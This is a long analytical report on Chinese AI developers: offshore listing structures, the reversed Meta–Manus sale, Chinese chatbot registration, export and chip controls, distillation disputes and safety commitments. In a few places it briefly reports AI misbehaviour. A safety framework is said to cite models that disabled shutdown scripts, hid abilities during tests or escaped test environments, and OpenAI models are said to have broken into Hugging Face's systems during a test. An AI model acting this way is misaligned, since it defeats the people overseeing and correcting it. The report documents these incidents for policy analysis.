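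1. The founders register the Cayman company and hold their shares through personal companies, often in the British Virgin Islands. If they live in China, they must register these holdings with the foreign-exchange authority.
2. Investors buy preferred shares in the Cayman company, usually with dollars.
3. The Cayman company sets up a Hong Kong company, which sets up a subsidiary in mainland China.
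4. If foreigners may own the business, the subsidiary runs it. If not, the founders own a separate Chinese company that holds the licences, and contracts pass its profits and its shareholders' votes to the subsidiary.
5. The Cayman company lists in Hong Kong or New York, where investors can sell their shares without having to move money out of China.

Moonshot's split between a Beijing company and a Cayman parent looked like the contract version.

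Start-ups chose this arrangement because offshore rules were looser and foreign markets had more money to invest, according to Now財經's *【新股IPO】路透:成立時間短紅籌禁境外上市* (2026). Cayman law also makes it easy to create shares with different rights, and investors can take disputes to courts and arbitrators outside mainland China.

Moonshot's founders are in a dispute with Recurrent AI, Yang Zhilin's first company. Besides the arbitration in Hong Kong, Recurrent is considering a lawsuit in the Cayman Islands against Moonshot's president, Zhang Yutong, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot execs in talks to settle dispute with shareholder* (2026), a Reuters report. Yang has denied any wrongdoing.

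Recurrent received 9.5 per cent of Moonshot's original shares. It and its investors want compensation equal to another 10.5 per cent of those shares, which one of Reuters' sources valued at more than $700 million. At a valuation of $30 billion, 10.5 per cent of the whole company would be worth $3.15 billion. If the source's estimate is close, the founders and other original shareholders have been diluted, and the original shares now make up about 22 per cent of Moonshot. Yang may have received more shares since, but his 51.8 per cent of the Beijing company is probably a poor guide to his share of the whole business.

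### What regulators changed in 2026

Since March 2023 Chinese businesses have had to file with the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) before listing abroad, even if their parent company is registered in the Cayman Islands. Many still used offshore parents, but by June 2026 tighter scrutiny of foreign capital was forcing more of them to take these structures apart, according to *China red-chip crackdown forces IPO hopefuls to rethink offshore listings* (Li, 2026). *China ODI Regulations 2026* (China Briefing, 2026) explains that new rules on outbound investment also affected offshore holding companies, founders' foreign-exchange registration and staff share plans.

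In November the CSRC went further and told some law firms that it would not approve red-chip companies' plans to list outside the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing to bar young 'red-chip' firms from listing outside mainland China* (2026), which relies on Reuters' unnamed sources. Now財經 reports that the restriction applies to companies formed after the 2023 rules took effect, which must first move their registration back to China. MiniMax registered in the Cayman Islands in 2021 and has already listed, so the restriction does not apply to it.

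Companies can still sell shares abroad after the change. A mainland company can list directly in Hong Kong by issuing H shares, as Zhipu did. Lianhe Zaobao's *北京收紧红筹企业境外上市监管* (2026) reports that some Chinese companies are now planning equivalent listings in Singapore. But when the parent company is Chinese, regulators have more control over the money it raises and over any later attempt to sell it or move it abroad.

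### How Moonshot moved onshore

Moonshot began to dismantle its offshore structure in July 2026, four months before the reported notice to law firms. It also asked its investors to approve a Hong Kong listing, according to *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough*. China Money Network's *Moonshot Files Confidential Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) reports that the company had raised more than $5.5 billion by September.

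Moonshot has not published the details, but companies usually unwind a red-chip structure like this:

1. The shareholders agree on what each of them will own in the Chinese company.
2. The Chinese company issues shares to the investors, and the Cayman company buys back or cancels their old ones. A fund with 5 per cent of the Cayman company would normally end up with 5 per cent of the Chinese one.
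3. The Chinese company takes over any staff, patents and subsidiaries that belonged to the offshore group, and the parties cancel the contracts that linked the two.
4. The shareholders settle any tax on the exchange and update their foreign-exchange registrations.
5. The Chinese company becomes a joint-stock company, the form it needs in order to list, and the owners close the empty Cayman company.

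The new structure was far enough along for Moonshot to file for its listing at the start of September. The last step, closing the Cayman company, seems to have taken longer. *Moonshot AI löst vor dem Börsengang die Cayman-Holding auf* (Seyfferth, 2026) still described it as under way in mid-November. This order is normal, because an empty company can take months to liquidate.

Moonshot's investors gain a clearer path to a listing but give up some advantages. Chinese law now governs their shares, so, like Zhipu's early shareholders, they will probably have to wait a year after the listing to sell.

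### Manus and the sale that Beijing reversed

Butterfly Effect, the company behind the AI agent Manus, went further than Moonshot and tried to leave China. It was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. Manus, launched in March 2025, can browse the internet and write reports for users. It runs on Western language models, not Butterfly Effect's own.

In spring 2025 the American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Butterfly Effect. The company then closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and re-registered in Singapore, partly to avoid the US limits on investing in Chinese AI, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). Critics call such moves "Singapore-washing". On 29 December 2025 Meta bought the company for more than $2 billion.

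The Chinese commerce ministry said in January that it would examine whether the deal complied with rules on technology exports and outbound investment. China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) reports that in April the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, announced that the purchase was prohibited under China's security review of foreign investment. The agency ordered the parties to undo it. Moving its registration to Singapore had not put Manus beyond Beijing's reach, since the agency still applied a review of foreign takeovers to it. Wendy Chang of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, sees the case as a signal that China won't tolerate attempts to get around its rules, according to China Money Network's *Tencent Enters Talks to Acquire Manus After Meta’s Deal Falls Through*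 (2026).

Former shareholders of Manus, including Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG, paid Meta $2 billion to buy the company back, according to a person close to Manus cited in Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026). Benchmark was not among the buyers named. Some reports instead credit Manus's founder, Xiao Hong, with the purchase.

Those investors did well. They had sold Manus to Meta when its annualised revenue was about $100 million, and they bought it back for a similar price after revenue had reportedly risen to about $500 million. In October, Manus raised more than $500 million from Boyu Capital, IDG Capital and existing shareholders, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026; the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). The round reportedly valued Manus at $4 billion, twice what the investors had paid Meta (Deutscher, *AI agent developer Manus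 raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation*, 2026).

Other founders and investors can't count on a similar result. Manus's backers had cash from the first sale and a business that kept growing while regulators reviewed the deal. American buyers may not be willing to take the risk with the next start-up. Manus has considered a joint venture registered in China, which could lead to a Hong Kong listing, though not before 2027.

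### Hong Kong, Shanghai or staying private

| Way out | What investors gain | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong listing | Foreign buyers, and money they can move freely | Young companies must register in China first |
| STAR Market listing in Shanghai | A market that accepts companies without profits and favours Chinese technology | Proceeds in yuan, under China's currency controls |
| Sale to a foreign company | Cash at once | Beijing may block or reverse it |
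| Staying private | No public accounts or daily share price to worry about | Investors can sell only if someone wants their shares and the company allows it |

Hong Kong is still the easiest route for investors who hold dollars. Share offerings there, led by technology companies, raised $41.2 billion between January and mid-August 2026, according to China Money Network.

Experts disagree about whether investors in Shanghai pay as much. Graylin and colleagues judge that companies on Shanghai's STAR Market sell for much less, relative to earnings or sales, than similar companies abroad. But according to TMTPost, mainland investors favour companies like Zhipu. Both could be right if investors pay a premium only for a few famous AI developers.

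A company may be able to list both in Hong Kong and on the mainland. In August the CSRC's chairman, Wu Qing, promised to support Hong Kong-listed companies that want to sell shares on the mainland, according to China Economic Review's *China to back HK firms for mainland listings* (2026). Zhipu and MiniMax already planned to do so. This suits the government, because a second listing in Shanghai gives mainland investors a share of the gains while foreign money keeps coming in.

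Private investors depend more on the founder. Early investors in Moonshot could show large paper gains as each new round raised the share price, but they needed to find a buyer to turn those gains into cash. DeepSeek's investors may be unable to sell even if they find a buyer, because of the reported five-year lock-up.

### Why some founders resist the state's money

Graylin and colleagues report that, besides cash, local governments offer office space, some computing power and access to city and provincial leaders, which companies often value most. In return, officials want jobs, tax revenue, innovation and social stability, because their superiors judge them on these. A city may therefore care more about where a start-up opens its next office than about the return on its shares.

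State shareholders suit companies that sell mainly in China, as Zhipu did when several cities invested in it. A national fund can also reassure other investors. Graylin and colleagues say that DeepSeek's valuation rests on its reputation as a national champion and the expectation of state support. They may underrate how much DeepSeek can earn from its models, but some investors probably see the fund's stake as a form of insurance.

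The same stake can put off customers abroad and give a foreign government a reason to restrict the company. MiniMax, which earns most of its revenue outside mainland China, has more to lose from this than Zhipu did when it worked mainly for Chinese institutions. Moonshot took an investment from China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, in May 2026, even though overseas customers supplied more than half of Moonshot's revenue at the time. Moonshot needed billions to train larger models, and few private investors could provide that much.

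### What public records can and can't show

Ownership is the easiest thing to trace. China's company register lists the shareholders of ordinary limited companies, which is how outsiders learned about DeepSeek's investment partnerships. Once a company becomes a joint-stock company, the register no longer records every change of shareholder. The Cayman Islands don't publish shareholder lists, so Moonshot's investors were largely hidden until it moved out of the Caymans. A Hong Kong prospectus names the main owners, and later filings show who holds 5 per cent or more of the voting shares.

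Voting power is harder to work out. Outsiders can calculate Yan Junjie's voting majority at MiniMax only because the company had to disclose its share classes. At Alibaba, a partnership of senior managers has the right to nominate most of the board, however many shares its members own. At private companies, vetoes and buy-back promises usually appear in contracts that outsiders never see, so the register can show that a fund owns 5 per cent of a start-up but not that it can block a sale.

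A small state stake can also carry unusual rights. In 2021 a state-owned company bought 1 per cent of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. The company register names the shareholder and the director, but does not record what the director asks for or how often managers agree.

State influence is hardest to trace when it is informal. An official can call a founder, delay an approval or steer a government contract towards a company even if the state owns no shares in it. No state body was among Manus's reported shareholders when Beijing ordered Meta to give it up. The size of the state's stake is therefore a poor guide to how much a company will do to keep officials happy.

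## What can the Chinese and US governments make them do?

Beijing can stop a Chinese company from launching a chatbot, selling itself to a foreign buyer or sending its senior staff abroad. Yet its binding rules for AI models deal mainly with what chatbots tell the Chinese public, and do not require developers to test for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack. Washington has no direct authority over these companies, so it pressures their suppliers, investors and customers. It can slow their work by denying them chips, but it can't recall a model whose weights are already public.

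| Measure | Legal force | Effect on the companies |
|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI rules (2023) | Binding | They must test and register a chatbot before offering it to the public in China |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | Guidance | No direct duties, but officials can use it as a yardstick |
| China's AI export controls (October 2026) | Draft, with a binding duty to register exports in the meantime | They would need licences for some exports and could not make others |
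| US chip controls (since 2022) | Binding on sellers | They can't legally buy Nvidia's best chips |
| US Entity List | Binding on suppliers | Listed companies lose most access to US technology |
| US list of Chinese military companies | Binding on the Pentagon | Listed companies lose US defence business and some reputation |

### What a chatbot needs before it can launch in China

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued the main rules with six other agencies in July 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, sound or video for the public in mainland China. Before launching a service that could influence public opinion, a company must assess its security and register it. In practice, this applies to nearly every chatbot. Companies don't need to register models they use only internally or for research.

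Registration usually works like this:

1. The company checks its training data and its model's answers, or pays a testing firm to do so.
2. It sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, along with its test questions and its list of blocked keywords.
3. Provincial officials put their own questions to the model and pass the application on to Beijing.
4. The CAC approves the service and publishes its name. It had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.

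The company's own tests follow a standard from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", such as subversion, separatism and damage to the country's image. The others cover discrimination, business misconduct such as stealing trade secrets, violations of people's rights and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions and must test the model on at least 1,000 of them. At least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable.

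In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of questions it should not answer and no more than 5 per cent of harmless ones. The second limit discourages companies from passing by blocking every mention of politics. The standard also requires companies to record where their training data came from, get consent to use personal information, and reject a source if more than 5 per cent of a sample from it is illegal or harmful.

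Officials' own tests seem more political than TC260's list. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that CAC officials were testing models from ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and 01.AI, and that many of the questions were about politically sensitive subjects and Xi Jinping. After launch, companies must remove illegal output and report it, and since September 2025 they have had to label AI-generated content. The CAC can order them to retrain a model or suspend a service.

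In the 2024 version of its standard, TC260 also told companies to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons. But it set no test or pass mark for these abilities, so a company can register a chatbot without finding out whether its model has them.

The commerce and science ministries control technology exports, the state planning agency reviews foreign takeovers, and the securities regulator decides on listings abroad.

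### Framework 3.0 is guidance

TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* on 14 September 2026, under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). It had issued earlier versions in 2024 and 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found that the second version showed growing concern about the abuse of open models and about loss of control, in which operators cannot reliably stop an AI system that acts against their wishes.

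TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) goes further than the first two versions. It cites reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities when they noticed a test, or broke out of a test environment and entered real computer systems. It warns that AI has begun to improve itself and that people may not be able to predict or control how fast this happens. It also criticises both open and closed releases. Users can strip the safeguards from an open model, and its developer can't repair every copy. Outsiders have trouble auditing a closed model, and its developer alone decides how its safeguards work.

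Wen Yuheng, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, says in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that the framework is not a binding law, but that regulators can measure companies against it. Wang Zhiwei, a CAC official, acknowledges in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China still lacks routine professional testing to detect contaminated training data, find backdoors in open-source components and measure the strength of a model's safeguards. Without such tests, officials can't easily tell whether a company has followed the guidance.

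However, guidance can become compulsory in practice. TC260's chatbot standard is also formally voluntary, but companies follow it because the CAC uses it to decide on registration. The CAC could do the same with parts of Framework 3.0, for instance by asking for evidence that a model does not resist being shut down. It has not rushed to add binding rules. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, which covers the second version, describes the annual updates as the CAC's way of keeping its influence without issuing new laws.

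### The export controls proposed in October 2026

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. Twenty-three concern AI, and the rest concern medicine and solar power. The commerce ministry's official announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), groups the AI technologies under large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) identifies the most capable systems as the main target.

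The ministries would ban exports of 14 technologies and require licences for 26 across AI, biomedicine and photovoltaics. According to Xinhua's report of the commerce ministry's explanation, the bans would cover AI that generates and alters malicious code. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that they would also cover the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and agents that serve defence, core government work or vital infrastructure. Exporting AI that helps find software flaws would require a licence.

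Whether a company needs a licence would depend on how foreigners use its model:

| Way of reaching foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, website or app | Outside the controls |
| Publishing the weights of a restricted model | Automatic licence |
| Running a restricted model on the company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's computers | Normal licence |
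| Technology already published openly | Outside the controls |

The ministry says an automatic licence would let a company export almost as soon as it reports what it is doing. The draft is therefore much milder than some Chinese proposals. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a three-tier plan by the law scholar Chen Bing. Developers would register basic models, submit frontier models to a security assessment, and in principle keep the most sensitive ones closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to ban the release of weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons.

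*AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based safety consultancy Concordia AI, said in October that the controls were "not the end of open weight". Catherine Thorbecke reaches a similar conclusion in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), but thinks Beijing is making clear that it could stop the flow of open models. She is probably right, because officials would no longer need a new law. They could make the automatic licence harder to get, or move a technology from the restricted list to the banned one.

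Models that are good at hacking are the hardest case, because a model that can find software flaws can often write code to exploit them. One model could therefore have both a restricted ability and a banned one. The automatic licence would not help its developer if officials decided that publishing the weights amounted to exporting banned technology. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the weights of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which the company promotes for its skill at finding flaws, were public by 22 October. The draft excludes technology that is already public, so it would not cover those weights. This gives developers that expect stricter rules a reason to publish early.

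The public could comment until 15 November. Until a final catalogue takes effect, companies need only register before they transfer a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or sell control of it to a foreigner. They must name the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected value, but the government has not yet claimed the power to refuse such exports. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration by 22 October, according to an account linked to the state broadcaster and cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

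### Chip controls and computers abroad

US chip controls limit how much computing power Chinese developers can buy. The United States restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, according to DigiChina's *Beyond DeepSeek*. A year later it extended the limits to the weaker versions Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.

In January 2026 the Commerce Department slightly relaxed its export controls on AI chips by agreeing to consider licences for Nvidia's H200, which is one generation behind its Blackwell line. An independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips, the buyer has to show that it has safeguards against military use, and Nvidia can sell China no more than half as many as it sells to US customers. Blackwell chips remained banned, and a US government memo repeated the ban in May.

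Even when the US government licenses a chip sale to a Chinese company, the company needs Beijing's permission to buy. Chinese customs officers turned H200s away in January because Beijing wants companies to buy domestic chips. Later that month, Reuters reported that Beijing would let ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent buy more than 400,000 H200s.

Developers can also rent chips in other countries. US export rules were written mainly to control who receives a chip and where it goes, so they are less clear about a company that logs in to someone else's data centre. On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wrote that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). If Moonshot bought the servers, which contain Blackwell chips, it would struggle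 to defend the purchase under US rules, but using someone else's GB300s is less clearly a breach. Kratsios wrote only that Moonshot had "likely" used the GB300s to train its models. Stan's *White House* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with the accusation.

Losing all access to computers abroad would be a serious setback for Moonshot, but it would not put the company out of business. Moonshot normally releases a major model about every six months. Without that access, it would expect to need 12 months or more, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

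In the leaked transcript of his May meeting with investors, DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says that China has 5 per cent of the United States' computing power and is two years behind as a result, and that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. Export controls explain only part of this gap, because Chinese companies also spend far less. According to Cheung and Wang, the four biggest US technology groups put at least $350 billion into AI in 2025, while their Chinese equivalents put in less than $40 billion.

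### The Entity List and the military-company list

The US Commerce Department put Zhipu and several subsidiaries on the Entity List in January 2025, saying that their AI research helped to modernise China's military. Suppliers now need a licence to sell them US technology, and the department normally refuses to grant one. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. Huawei has been on the list since 2019, and the department added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025.

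The listing did not stop Zhipu from growing, because the company could run its models on Chinese chips. The Entity List also does not stop Americans from using a listed company's models. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a US company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face wanted to study the attack with frontier models from US laboratories, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on its own computers instead (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*).

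The Pentagon keeps a separate list of companies it considers linked to China's military. It added Tencent in January 2025, which Tencent called a mistake. In February 2026 it published a new version that included Alibaba and Baidu, then quickly withdrew it. Alibaba denied any military role and threatened to sue. The United States expanded the list in June, and China retaliated by barring exports of goods with military uses to ten US companies, according to Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026).

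This list bars the Pentagon from signing contracts with the companies on it and, from 2027, from buying their products through third parties. It does not stop those companies from buying chips. For a group that sells mainly to Chinese consumers, the greater risk is that cautious foreign investors and customers will stay away.

### The distillation dispute

US companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of building their models partly by copying the answers of American ones. Anthropic, which has published the most detail, in February 2026 attributed about 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said it had traced them through IP addresses, request metadata and information from other companies. Anthropic also reported that some of Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff, and that MiniMax moved nearly half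 its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release. These details make the accusation credible, but Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check who controlled the accounts.

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models. A year later it told a congressional committee that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had got around its restrictions by sending requests through other companies' services. In July 2026 Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. He said Moonshot had an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching US models to avoid detection.

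The companies have said little in response. Moonshot did not answer requests for comment on Kratsios's post. DeepSeek gave its fullest reply when *Nature* published its R1 paper in September 2025. It said that V3's training data included web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models, but that it had not added those answers deliberately. This would not explain the later exchanges with Claude, because someone had to request them.

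Even if the accusations are true, they don't show how much the Chinese models gained. The number of exchanges is large enough to matter, since DeepSeek used only about 800,000 examples to teach R1's style of reasoning to smaller models. But Uren reports that Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, wrote that K3's performance could not be "explained away by distillation". Ball's opinion carries some weight because OpenAI would benefit if people believed the opposite. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert also thinks critics overstate the effect, according to Uren.

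More recent evidence suggests otherwise. According to Radar Digital's *US restrictions delay Z.ai and Moonshot AI models* (2026), chip limits and new protections against distillation could delay Zhipu's GLM-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K4 until 2027. If the companies can't keep to their schedules without training on American models' answers, distillation must have helped them considerably. But nobody has separated the effect of the new protections from that of the chip shortage.

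The accusations have brought more threats than penalties. In July the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". Two months later US cloud companies were negotiating with Moonshot over K3 and American banks were working on Moonshot's stock-market listing, which they would be unlikely to do if the Treasury had imposed sanctions. But US labs have acted on their own. OpenAI blocked access from China in 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than half Chinese-owned, wherever they operate.

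### What each government can enforce

Beijing has the most power when a company needs its permission. It can delay a launch, a listing or a business trip without giving a reason, and the company is unlikely to overturn the decision in court. Beijing has less control over whether its technical goals are met. According to the Financial Times, DeepSeek tried to train R1's successor on Huawei's chips after officials encouraged it to, but the attempt failed.

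Chinese AI companies rarely defy Beijing in public, but they may be able to influence its policies in private. In early July 2026, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models. Officials also raised the idea of treating leaks of AI technology as a national security offence. Three months later, the ministry proposed licensing open releases almost automatically. It said it had listened to the main companies before drafting the rules, according to 凤凰网's transcript of its answers to journalists.

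Lobbying may not have been decisive, because the government has its own reasons to keep models open. Cheung and Wang point out that Chinese officials, banks and soldiers can run an open model on secret data without an internet connection, and that Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to it. Graham Webster writes in Tech Policy Press that sharing strong models earns China goodwill abroad.

Companies can fight Washington more openly than they can fight Beijing. Xiaomi sued after the Pentagon put it on an earlier military list in January 2021. A US judge blocked the decision in March, and the Pentagon removed the company in May. Other Chinese companies have since lost similar cases, so Alibaba could not count on the same result.

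Washington can make a Chinese model more expensive to build, but its main weakness is that it can't stop the company from publishing it. Lawfare describes sanctions, the Entity List and prosecutions as tools that restrict what goes into Chinese AI, while Chinese cities reward developers with subsidies and vouchers for computing power. Lee (2026) writes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that neither government has used its powers to make the companies slow down, and that neither agreed to do so when Xi visited Washington in September.

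The United States could still forbid Americans to use Chinese models, as it did with the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2024. A ban would hurt Moonshot and MiniMax, which earn much of their revenue abroad. Uren opposes a complete ban because open Chinese models are cheap, can run on a company's own computers and help defend against hackers. A ban would also be hard to enforce against anyone who had already downloaded the weights, and criminals would be the least likely to delete them.

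## What have the companies promised and done about safety?

Chinese AI companies have signed three sets of voluntary safety commitments since 2024. The strictest set came from a summit in Seoul, and none of its Chinese signatories had fulfilled it by autumn 2025. In the second half of 2026, four companies took more concrete steps. ByteDance's Seed laboratory set up a safety department, Moonshot removed hacking-related data from a model's training, and Zhipu delayed publishing a model's weights to test the model first. DeepSeek published research on misbehaving agents and then a safety framework. Outsiders can check only parts of this work.

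### What the companies signed

| Commitments | Date | Chinese signatories | Main promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | May 2024 | Zhipu; MiniMax and 01.AI joined later | Publish a safety framework with risk thresholds, and hold back a model that would exceed them |
| AI Safety Commitments, AI Industry Alliance | December 2024 | 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent | Test models before and after release, and fix security flaws |
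| Updated commitments, WAIC | July 2025 | Five companies joined; DeepSeek did not sign | Also assess how people could misuse AI in "frontier fields" |

Companies that signed in Seoul agreed to publish their frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Each framework had to define the level of risk the company would consider intolerable and explain what it would do as a model approached that level. They also agreed not to develop or release a model if they could not reduce its risk enough. Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Tencent did not sign.

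None of the Chinese signatories had kept these promises when AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reviewed them in autumn 2025, and compliance in other countries was patchy. Neither Zhipu nor MiniMax appears to have published a framework since. 01.AI needs one less because it stopped training its own language models in 2025.

The December 2024 commitments came from an industry body linked to a state research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) quotes a pledge to "conduct safety assessments before models and services are made public". The companies also promised continued testing, including red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

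AI Frontiers considers this text very close to the Seoul commitments, but the pledges that Zhang and colleagues quote are about procedures and do not define a level of danger at which a company must stop. Chinese law already required a security assessment before a company could launch a public chatbot, so signatories could keep part of their promise by obeying the law. They could also run the tests without publishing the results, which makes it hard to tell who has complied.

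DeepSeek has not explained why it was missing from the July 2025 list. According to Zhang and colleagues, the company has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but did not publish the results. Whether a company signed is therefore a poor guide to how much testing it does.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026), a report with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax, proposes shared ways to verify whether developers keep their safety commitments. Where a failure could cause widespread and lasting harm, it recommends testing for dangerous abilities before release and setting thresholds in advance. The report does not represent its contributors' official positions, so none of the four companies has committed itself to these proposals.

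Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to make safety frameworks compulsory. They argue that such frameworks would fit China's emergency system, which already requires preparation and monitoring before a disaster. A legal duty would also remove the advantage a company can gain by testing less than its competitors.

### The Association and the Shanghai framework

The China AI Safety and Development Association began work in February 2025, on the sidelines of the Paris summit. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that the association's founders presented it as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Unlike the British and American institutes, it is a network of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology.

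Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister and its main public representative; Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner; and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council. The group's founding document calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe or threaten human existence.

But in autumn 2025 the Association had no dedicated staff or budget, according to AI Frontiers. It mainly represented China in international discussions and was not set up to test models itself. An official at the state planning agency had confirmed that the government backed it, but the Association's exact relationship with the government was unclear.

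Its members do the technical work. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework for developers to adopt. It covers dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and uses two thresholds to sort models into three zones:

- **Green:** the model is below the "yellow line", an early warning. The developer can release it as usual and keep monitoring it.
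- **Yellow:** the model has crossed the yellow line but not the "red line". The developer adds protections and oversight, and controls who can use the model.
- **Red:** the model has crossed the red line, which marks an unacceptable risk. The developer suspends further development or release.

One red line for biology, according to Zhang and colleagues, is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". The framework recommends measuring this partly with WMDP-Bio, which has multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, and LAB-Bench, which tests practical research skills. It also recommends that developers estimate a model's abilities before training, test them before release and keep monitoring them afterwards.

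A model that answers most of the biology questions correctly has dangerous knowledge, but a beginner who used it might still fail in a laboratory. It is therefore hard to judge what score shows that a model would really make the work easier for a beginner, and a company that wants to release its model has a reason to set that score high.

Shanghai AI Laboratory trains large models itself, so it has the skills to make such judgements, but companies don't have to accept its conclusions. Paul Triolo, who wrote another part of Graylin and colleagues' report, found little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to a company's model before release. The laboratory also has a conflict of interest, because its own models compete with those it might evaluate.

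### ByteDance creates a safety department

ByteDance reorganised its safety work twice in 2026. In August it formed a company-wide department for AI data and safety, at the same level as Seed and Douyin, its Chinese video app, according to TechNode's *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department* (2026). In October Seed created its own Model-Alignment & Preparedness department. The state-backed newspaper The Paper called Seed the first frontier lab in China to set up a separate department of this kind.

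Yan Lin leads Seed's new department. TechNode's *ByteDance’s Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026), citing an internal email obtained by The Paper, reports that the department's first members came from Seed's Responsible AI and Chat teams. They write rules for how models should behave, train models to follow them and test whether they do. They also work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and on keeping AI agents within the limits that users set.

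Seed announced that it would hire ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that Seed promised the safety team computing capacity comparable to that of the teams building frontier models. Seed also planned to seek independent testing.

These promises are unusually specific for a Chinese developer, but they concern resources and future work. Outsiders can't see how many chips the department receives or whether it can delay a release. Yan originally reported to Wu Yonghui. Wu's successor, Liang Rubo, is also ByteDance's chief executive, so he could give the department more authority, but he is under pressure to help Doubao catch up.

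### Moonshot removes hacking data from training

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking before publishing its weights. According to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related material from the training text and the simulated tasks used for reinforcement learning. It kept general programming material so the model would remain good at coding.

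This approach suits open-weight models. An attacker can train away a model's refusals, but teaching it a skill it never learned takes more data and work.

Moonshot compared K3.1 Pro with a similar version that it had trained without these measures. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81 per cent and the other version 90.5 per cent. If the score is the share of tasks completed, K3.1 Pro failed twice as often but still completed about four in five tasks. It also scored higher than its predecessor, K3.

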